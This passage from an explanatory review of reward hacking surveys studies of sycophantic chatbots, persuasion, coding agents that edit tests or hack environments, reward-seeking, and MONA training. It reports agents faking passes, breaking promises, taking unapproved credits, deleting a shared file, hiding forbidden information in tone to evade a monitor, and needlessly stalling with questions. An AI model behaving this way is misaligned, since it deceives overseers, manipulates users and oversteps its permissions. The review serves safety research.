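| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers judged right, before | Wrong answers judged right, after |
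|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely improved. The question-answering model got better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, a wrong program passed all of these tests but only 26.8% of the full set. An earlier wrong program had passed 58.3% of the full set, and evaluators could easily find its mistake.

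When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The experiment also shows that a model can learn people's weaknesses from an imitation of their judgement and exploit them in people it has never encountered. The evaluators would presumably have caught more errors if they had had more than three minutes, but few users spend that long checking a reply. The experiment is good evidence that models can game approval, but it doesn't show a model changing what anyone wants.

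### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Stored memories of past conversations also made it worse in some cases.

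In OpenAI's tests before release, the update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users had responded well. The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, much the same signal that had helped train the model, so they couldn't reveal that the signal could be gamed.

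Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some models early.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But it also lengthens the horizon, which is why converting Bob to conspiracy theories increased the chatbot's reward.

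The episode shows that training on approval can go wrong in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The company caught the problem within days because the flattery was obvious across ordinary conversations, but flattery aimed at 2% of users would have been much harder to spot.

### Live ratings and where sycophancy starts

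In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which chatbot replies users of Meta AI would mark with a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Meta randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the heart reward had in training.

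| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so a 28% rise is about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The chatbot's tone became noticeably more cheerful, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The heart predictor sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, because people seldom give a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot repeatedly ended its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the goodbye may have prompted them to give one.

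Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta AI a week or two later. That correlation doesn't show that earning extra hearts makes people more satisfied. The trial shows that rewarding approval changes how a deployed chatbot behaves, but it didn't measure whether users changed.

The coding company Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' responses as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this made users 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up. But Composer also learned to ask needless clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of replies containing edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

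Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because people with work to finish notice when a tool doesn't help. This is a fair point about code, which eventually has to run, but it is weaker for advice, because a user whom a chatbot has persuaded to approve of its reply has no reason to complain.

Ratings may also be a smaller cause of sycophancy than these cases suggest. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models at each stage of training, first on general text, then on example conversations, and then on preferences between pairs of replies. On three benchmarks, the models reached at least 92% of their final sycophancy score before the preference stage. That stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

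A developer therefore can't assume that a flattering chatbot learned to flatter from its users. But Yang and colleagues studied fixed sets of preferences, not a loop in which a model talks with users and is retrained on their ratings. The benchmarks also give an overall rate, and in the simulations that rate stayed flat while the model learned to target a few people.

### How far chatbots move opinions

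The harm also depends on how much a chatbot can change people, which in direct contests is a great deal. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters, among others, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, mainly because they could produce more information faster. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a charity.

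In such experiments, people have agreed to discuss a chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used a normal chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

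| Treatment | Shift in opinion, standard deviations | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 points (95% interval 16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the argument, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create opportunities. This only partly explains the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one.

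The result is evidence against the fear that a company could quietly shift public opinion by editing a chatbot's instructions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the lack of visible cases outside studies, though covert influence would be hard to detect even if it were common.

It is less informative about training on approval, which would rarely teach a chatbot to argue against its users. Participants who received the covert arguments were less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. Velez and colleagues also used a reward model, as a stand-in for users' tastes, to score covert and openly persuasive replies to the same messages. The openly persuasive replies, which use the approach that changed people's minds, scored lower. Training on approval mostly rewards telling people that they are right. Yang and colleagues cite research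 in which conversations with sycophantic models made people more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident, a kind of influence that the basic income experiment didn't test.

### A small average and a vulnerable few

An average shift of 1 percentage point could mean that everyone became slightly more likely to change sides, or that 2% of people became 50 points more likely to and nobody else changed. About 1,150 people who had used the covert chatbot completed the final survey, so 2% of them would be 23 people. If all 23 had changed sides and nobody else had, the average would have moved by 2 points, which is within the study's margin of error.

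Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.060 standard deviations among people who already trusted the chatbot and 0.021 among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their chatbot followed the same restrained instructions with everyone. A chatbot trained on ratings could learn which people respond to which kind of pressure, and the resulting harm might be a relapse into drug use rather than a change of political opinion.

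That possibility doesn't show that any deployed chatbot does this. Williams and colleagues used prompts to create simulated users who would reward harmful encouragement, and nobody has measured how many real users would do the same. Real ratings are sparse, and companies combine them with other rewards that may outweigh a small gain from targeting such users. But Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. Those cases fit the simulations, but the chatbots could also have learned to go along with users during earlier training.

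A company could distinguish between these explanations by training two versions of its chatbot, one with user ratings and one without, and comparing their replies to the same high-risk messages. It would have to include the notes and other cues the chatbot receives in real use, and report results for vulnerable users separately. Outsiders can send test messages to a finished chatbot, but as Williams and colleagues note, only the developer can check its behaviour on the conversations that trained it.

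## Agents that alter the tests and files that define their task

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run programs. Developers often give the agent a faulty program and a set of tests, which check whether the program returns the right output for a given input. If the agent's reward depends on passing the tests, it can earn the reward by repairing the program or by editing the tests until the faulty program passes.

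Write A for the agent's actions, P for the program, F for the test file, T for the test results and R for the reward. The two routes are

$$A \to P \to T \to R, \qquad A \to F \to T \to R.$$

The developer wants the agent to earn its reward through P. But the test file also lies on a path from the agent's decision to the reward, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the test file.

Editing the tests pays off sooner than waking the sleeper, which took the bedside monitor at least four minutes to profit from. Suppose a coding agent manages to repair a program 60% of the time, while editing the tests always works. If passing earns one point, honest work earns 0.6 points on average and editing earns 1, both within the same task. A developer who ignores all rewards from later tasks therefore leaves the incentive in place. (An agent that writes easy tests for its own later work is different,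 because it has to wait for the gain.)

A test file defines the task and measures success at it, so editing the file changes the task and is also a form of reward tampering. Rerunning the developer's original tests would expose the edit. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) describe the same problem in agents that build machine-learning models. These agents can raise their reported score by modifying the code that computes it.

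Agents can also alter files that are part of the task but aren't used to score it. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat a chess engine that was too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. A win from an edited position is a win only in the narrow sense that the monitor's predictions about someone it has woken are correct.

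### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) distinguishes cheating from solving the task without requiring anyone to interpret what an agent did. Its tasks come from two standard coding benchmarks, with the tests changed to contradict the written specification. For instance, if the specification asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, a changed test might require the function to report that 7 is not prime. A correct function fails that test, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification, and its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

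In some tasks, one expected answer in the tests was wrong. In others, a test appeared twice with different expected answers, so no ordinary program could pass both. For the larger tasks, the researchers discarded any changed tests that the benchmark's own solution or an unmodified program could pass. Agents could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times. They were instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

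When one test expected a wrong answer, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of short, self-contained problems but on 76% of tasks that involved repairing a real software project with many files. When the larger projects had contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. Developers have since released several generations of models, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the same method can still be used to test them.

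Some of this cheating didn't alter the environment. On the larger projects with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open model, edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, but GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, including programs that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Restoring the original test file wouldn't expose such a program if the file still contained the same test. Making the files read-only worked best against models that relied on editing them. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

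Zhong and colleagues also had language models read the agents' transcripts. These monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on short problems but only 42–65% on the larger projects. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found a language-model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases.

Impossible tests can't show how often an agent cheats when honest work would succeed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting detectable shortcuts in an existing set of terminal and coding tasks, so software can record whether an agent uses one. To find out why agents take shortcuts, though, an experimenter also has to vary what the shortcut achieves.

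### Blocking the honest route

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to validate an audit of a ledger and can make the audit pass by moving funds into a restricted reserve. In another, it has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall and can take another team's credits without approval. Shortcuts in other tasks include disabling the controls that would shut down a training run.

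Ten models did every task three times in each of eight variants, for 1,680 runs. The researchers scored the runs mainly by checking the final state of the files and services. The paper gives the counts for variants A and H, and the other counts in the table are derived from the differences and overall total it reports.

| Variant | Conditions | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Shortcut useful but forbidden, official route open | 4 |
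| B | As A, but with monitoring | 6 |
| C | As A, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| D | As A, but success is critical | 4 |
| E | As D, with existential stakes added | 3 |
| F | As A, but the shortcut is permitted | 17 |
| G | As F, but the shortcut is useless | 1 |
| H | As A, but the official route is blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. Variants F and G are the most informative pair because the agent has permission to take the shortcut in both, and only the shortcut's usefulness changes. Making the shortcut useless cut the rate by 7.6 percentage points, so these agents were not taking shortcuts at random or merely because they were allowed to.

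Variants F and G permitted the shortcut, however, so their results don't show that agents will break a rule to succeed. In some runs of variant H, agents did use a forbidden shortcut, although they left it alone in 173 of the 210 runs. When the official route in the budget task was blocked, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

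The overall rate was 5.1%, but it varied widely by model and task. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 cases.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. A run counts as cheating if the agent interferes with the scoring, meets a goal by means that defeat its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

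| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are too imprecise to rank adjacent models in the table. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far larger than that interval, which shows that very capable agents needn't cheat often. The figures also include boundary crossings that don't alter anything that defines the task.

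Rates from different organisations aren't directly comparable either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

There is less evidence from everyday use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user-reported incidents, 45 of which an automated classifier labelled as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks agents completed normally.

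### Whether agents misunderstand the instructions

An agent might edit a test because it thinks the developer wants the tests to pass by any means. If so, clearer instructions should stop it, and sometimes they do. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The loosest wording told agents both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. They couldn't do both, so an agent that cheated to pass the tests wasn't clearly disobeying.

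On the larger projects, though, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity challenges and found that explicit prohibitions and warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated under the harshest instructions, and some cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test infrastructure. In *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, agents given an impossible sorting task often hacked the tests despite an explicit ban, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest.

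The transcripts from *Instrumental Choices* are also evidence against simple misunderstanding. A review found that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts aimed at completing the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy before acting.

Some agents may understand the rule but have no acceptable way to fail. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end an impossible task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the blocked variant with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding either an approved way to report the obstacle or a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4. The same shortcut was available each time, so its usefulness alone can't explain how often the agents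 took it.

### Whether agents copy other agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and can see what their teammates have submitted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether seeing a cheat causes more cheating. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. Trying to raise the score doesn't explain this well, since the label indicated that the cheat hadn't worked.

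The cheating also carried over when Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record of submissions. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

But copying a teammate can't be how all of this cheating starts. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. They may have been repeating a habit from training. In variants F and G of *Instrumental Choices*, agents almost stopped taking shortcuts when the shortcuts served no purpose, so a completely blind habit is unlikely to explain those shortcuts. Even so, an agent trying only to finish the user's task would show the same pattern as one trying to get a high score.

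### What the agent believes the grader wants

To separate these two aims, an experimenter has to make the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) reward something different from what is wanted by the people the model works for. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

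They used checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training. For each comparison, they fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how an AI behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

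Giving the two parties opposing preferences matters because, in the pilot runs, models that learned one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it. A model that followed the grader might therefore have been trying to please its users.

In the main honesty test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and can then complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

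| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the behaviour, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. A fixed habit of breaking promises would not depend on what the model believes the grader rewards. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

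Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints sided with the grader more often simply because they were better at absorbing documents. They taught the models conflicting preferences about harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew on average, though the growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users and leadership, or between either of them and an invented EU law, so a general improvement in absorbing documents is an unlikely explanation.

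Højmark and colleagues applied the same method to two open models that Redwood Research had trained on coding problems in a way that led them to edit the test files. They measured how much each model's coding style shifted towards whatever it believed the grader preferred. The average shift rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, and a narrow habit of editing them would give a model no reason to change its quotation marks or loops. In gpt-oss-120b at least, learning to edit tests seems to have come with a broader tendency to please the grader. This fits the theory that training can spread a general routine for finding out what earns reward.

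The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in unintended ways. It also comes from versions without safety training, so it doesn't show how strongly released models seek reward.

Low cheating rates are harder to interpret when a model aims for a good grade. Such a model will behave well in a test if it believes the grader penalises cheating, so it will score much like a model that tries to do the task as intended. A developer could distinguish them by teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, then running both through the same cheating scenarios. If only the copy that expected a reward for cheating edited the tests, the other copy's good behaviour would depend on its belief about the grader.

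## Shortening how far ahead the agent is rewarded

An agent that isn't rewarded for later steps has no reason to make them easier. The bedside monitor gains from its alarm only if at least four minutes count toward its reward, so a developer could protect the sleeper by counting only three. But researchers have given conflicting advice about the horizon. Carroll and colleagues cite some papers that recommend myopic training to avoid influence and others that give examples of influence rewarded within a single step. They also cite a 2019 talk on YouTube's recommender suggesting that a longer horizon can remove some kinds of influence. They explain the disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon, which can work against each other.

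### More influence, and more time for it to pay

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 20 exchanges to teach a user a difficult idea, or to wear down their resistance to a bad one, a system trained on five exchanges at a time cannot finish either during training, but a system trained on 20 can.

A longer horizon also gives the agent more time to make up for any reward it loses by influencing the person. In the dynamic-reward model, converting Bob to conspiracy theories brought a net gain only from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for systems that score each step by the person's rating at the time. They assume that the person has only two possible reward functions, an original and a changed one, that the outcome of every action is certain, and that the person can never change back. If the system could get a higher average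 rating per step from the changed person than it could ever get from the original one, then every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

This happens because a one-off cost stays the same size while a gain at every step keeps adding up. Suppose a reader rates each post in a feed at 5, and that 50 posts the reader rates at 0 would turn them into someone who rates every later post at 5.1 (the figures are invented). Over H posts, changing the reader pays when

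$$5.1(H-50) > 5H, \quad \text{that is, when } H > 2550.$$

At 50 posts a day, that takes 51 days. A smaller advantage or a larger loss would make it take longer, but some horizon would always be long enough.

Real people are less predictable than the theorem assumes, and many can change back. But the theorem's conditions are sufficient, not necessary. The agent still gets more reward by converting Bob, even though he can change back and the theorem therefore doesn't cover him.

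### When the shortest horizon does the harm

The third effect favours long horizons, because a short one can hide the long-run cost of influence. Carroll and colleagues' example is a recommender that can show a user news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement at first, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, and they then engage less. In this version with invented figures, clickbait destroys a reader's trust and news restores it:

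| Clicks per step | Reader trusts the site | Reader has lost trust |
|---|---|---|
| News | 6 | 3 |
| Clickbait | 8 | 4 |

Clickbait gets more clicks in both columns, so a recommender with a horizon of one step always shows it. Over ten steps, it gets 8 clicks and then 4 at a time, for a total of 44. Showing news throughout would get 60. The best ten-step policy gets 62 by showing news nine times and clickbait once at the end, when there are no later clicks to lose. Carroll and colleagues find the same switch to clickbait on the last step in their version. A recommender that always plans ten steps ahead never reaches the last step of its plan, so it keeps showing news.

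According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. If people lost sleep over a feed but kept clicking, no horizon would be long enough for the reward to reflect that harm.

A given kind of influence may involve any combination of the three effects. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people, and that the best one depends on the application. A very short horizon also makes a system less capable, because the system can't learn to take actions that help only later.

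### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the short horizon without losing the ability to plan. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA). An overseer, either a person or another model, judges how promising each step looks for the rest of the task, and this judgement becomes part of the reward for that step.

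Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i on

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

MONA trains it on

$$r_i^I + r_i^A,$$

where the first term is the step's immediate reward and the second is the overseer's approval. The agent still works through whole tasks during training. The training program then cuts each attempt into single steps, adds the approval to each step's own reward, and updates the policy as if every step had been a complete task. A success at step ten does nothing to strengthen what the agent did at step one.

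The overseer has to base approval on their own prediction of what an action will lead to. They may take weeks to decide, ask the agent to explain itself or commission research, but they must not wait to see the actual outcome. If approval depended on that outcome, training would again reward earlier steps for later success.

Under MONA, a bedside monitor that sounds its alarm at 5 a.m. loses that minute's point and gets whatever approval the overseer thinks the alarm deserves. The easy predictions that follow don't count in its favour. The method can still allow changes that people want, because the overseer could approve of the alarm if the sleeper had a train to catch.

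Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about control incentives. A MONA agent choosing an action has a control incentive on the state that the action leads to, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. An agent trained in the ordinary way has a control incentive on all the states and rewards that follow the action. The proof applies the graphical criterion. In ordinary training, a path runs from the action through each later state to that state's reward. In the MONA diagram, the utility that the action is trained on includes neither later rewards nor anything downstream of them, so no path through a later state reaches that utility.

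The criterion can rule incentives out but can't establish that they exist, so the theorem supports a firmer conclusion about MONA than about ordinary training. But it assumes that training follows the diagram. Myopic learners failed Krueger and colleagues' unit tests when an outer loop compared whole agents. A developer who chose between several MONA-trained models by their results in use would be adding such a loop.

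### Writing easy tests

In the main experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, worked on each programming problem in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, then wrote code to pass them. A separate, fixed copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The training set had 649 problems, and the researchers ran each training method ten times.

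The model therefore helped to define its own next task. Suppose its code would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and 100% of a trivial set, and that both sets are correct and get full marks. The experiment gave the tests a tenth of the weight of the code, so, leaving out the length penalty, the rewards would be:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | What ordinary training credits to the tests | What MONA credits to the tests |
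|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it switched to programs that always returned the same value. For the sorting task, the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent earned a higher measured reward, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. Both agents had the same raters and rewards, and both tried easy tests during training, so the difference came from whether the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests.

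However, the last column of the table contains a tie, so it is unclear why the MONA agent wrote good tests. Filan (2025) asked Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, about this in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the rating model gave higher ratings to more comprehensive tests, even though it was instructed to judge only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

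Lindner defended the set-up as realistic, arguing that a person checking the tests would also find ten copies of the same one strange, and might mark them down without working out why the agent wrote them. MONA needs only this slight preference, because no other reward favors the easy tests. But if the first step of a bad plan looked as good as an honest step, the result would depend on which the model tended to try. The experiment shows that MONA removes the incentive to write easy tests, but not what a model would do if the overseer had no preference.

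The researchers also had to make the task artificially hard. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement during training, they told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly affected what the model explored.

### Hidden messages and a blocked camera

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided whether to grant the loan from the summary alone. The model could therefore choose what information it would have when making the decision. In the invented data, Welsh applicants always deserved a loan and English ones never did, while an applicant's income and expenses indicated the right decision 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7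 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

The agent with ordinary training scored well above the 0.4 limit, while the MONA agent scored close to it. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, and a monitor that penalised references to nationality almost never found any. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent's summary described a very low ratio of debt to income when the application called her Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when it called her English. Switching the nationality labels greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score and left the MONA agent's unchanged.

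In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The monitor therefore doesn't explain why the agent hid the information, though the agent did pass it on because it was rewarded for correct decisions.

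In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, the researchers varied the horizon. An agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. It blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. When the researchers made blocking the camera more complicated, the agent learned to do it only at longer horizons.

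In another test, they used MONA to retrain an agent that always blocked the camera. It dropped the habit about as quickly as a new agent learned the intended behaviour. Training replaced the habit because the overseer's approval favoured the intended behaviour. Only removing a reward may leave a trained habit in place.

Farquhar and colleagues built these environments to produce multi-step cheating, so the results don't show how common it is. They also tried and failed to produce it in a series of auctions, where they expected two agents with ordinary training to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of co-ordinating, including signalling through the size of their bids, but then went back to bidding normally, as they did under MONA.

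### What the overseer can't foresee

MONA makes it hard for an agent to learn plans that work for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that top players first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved of the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

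In principle, MONA needn't make an agent perform worse. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval for each action equals the reward an optimal agent could still expect afterwards. If approval is instead based on how well an expert would do after that action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But both proofs define success by the same reward that the agent might exploit. In Camera Dropbox, an optimal agent blocks the camera, so approval based on that agent's expected reward would teach the agent in training to block it too. The researchers avoided this by calculating approval from the behaviour they wanted. This was easy because the environment is a grid, but it would be hard in a task that nobody fully understands.

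A developer can recover some performance by counting rewards from the next few steps and ignoring later ones. Lengthening the horizon this way usually makes the agent more capable and more likely to cheat, but neither effect is certain. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent with a horizon of one step earns 91 points in total, while one with a horizon of two earns −91. An agent may also take the first step of a harmful plan because that step looks good in itself, and later be close enough to the payoff to finish. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that a MONA agent will never cheat over several steps.

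They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually detect and correct those systems' cheating. Its drawbacks are easier to justify when an agent might cheat without anyone noticing. Training an agent against a monitor can make unnoticed cheating more likely, since the agent may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving well.

### Winning approval in a single step

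Under the theorem, the agent still has a control incentive on the approval itself, so it has a reason to make each step look as good as possible to the overseer, including by misleading them. MONA therefore doesn't prevent sycophancy, which can succeed in one reply. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users even with a horizon of only one or two turns.

A one-step horizon can't stop a system from exploiting a score that it can already exploit in one step. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a chatbot one reply at a time against a model that scores replies. The scores kept rising, but results on a separate evaluation improved at first and then fell. Training on whole conversations produced much the same pattern and some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once.

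In the test-writing experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each tested input and returned the expected answer. MONA doesn't prevent this, because the cheating and its reward fall in the same step, but the length penalty discouraged it. Lindner argues that developers can find and fix single-step cheating more easily, because one step gives an agent fewer ways to deceive them and less chance to reach situations that people don't understand.

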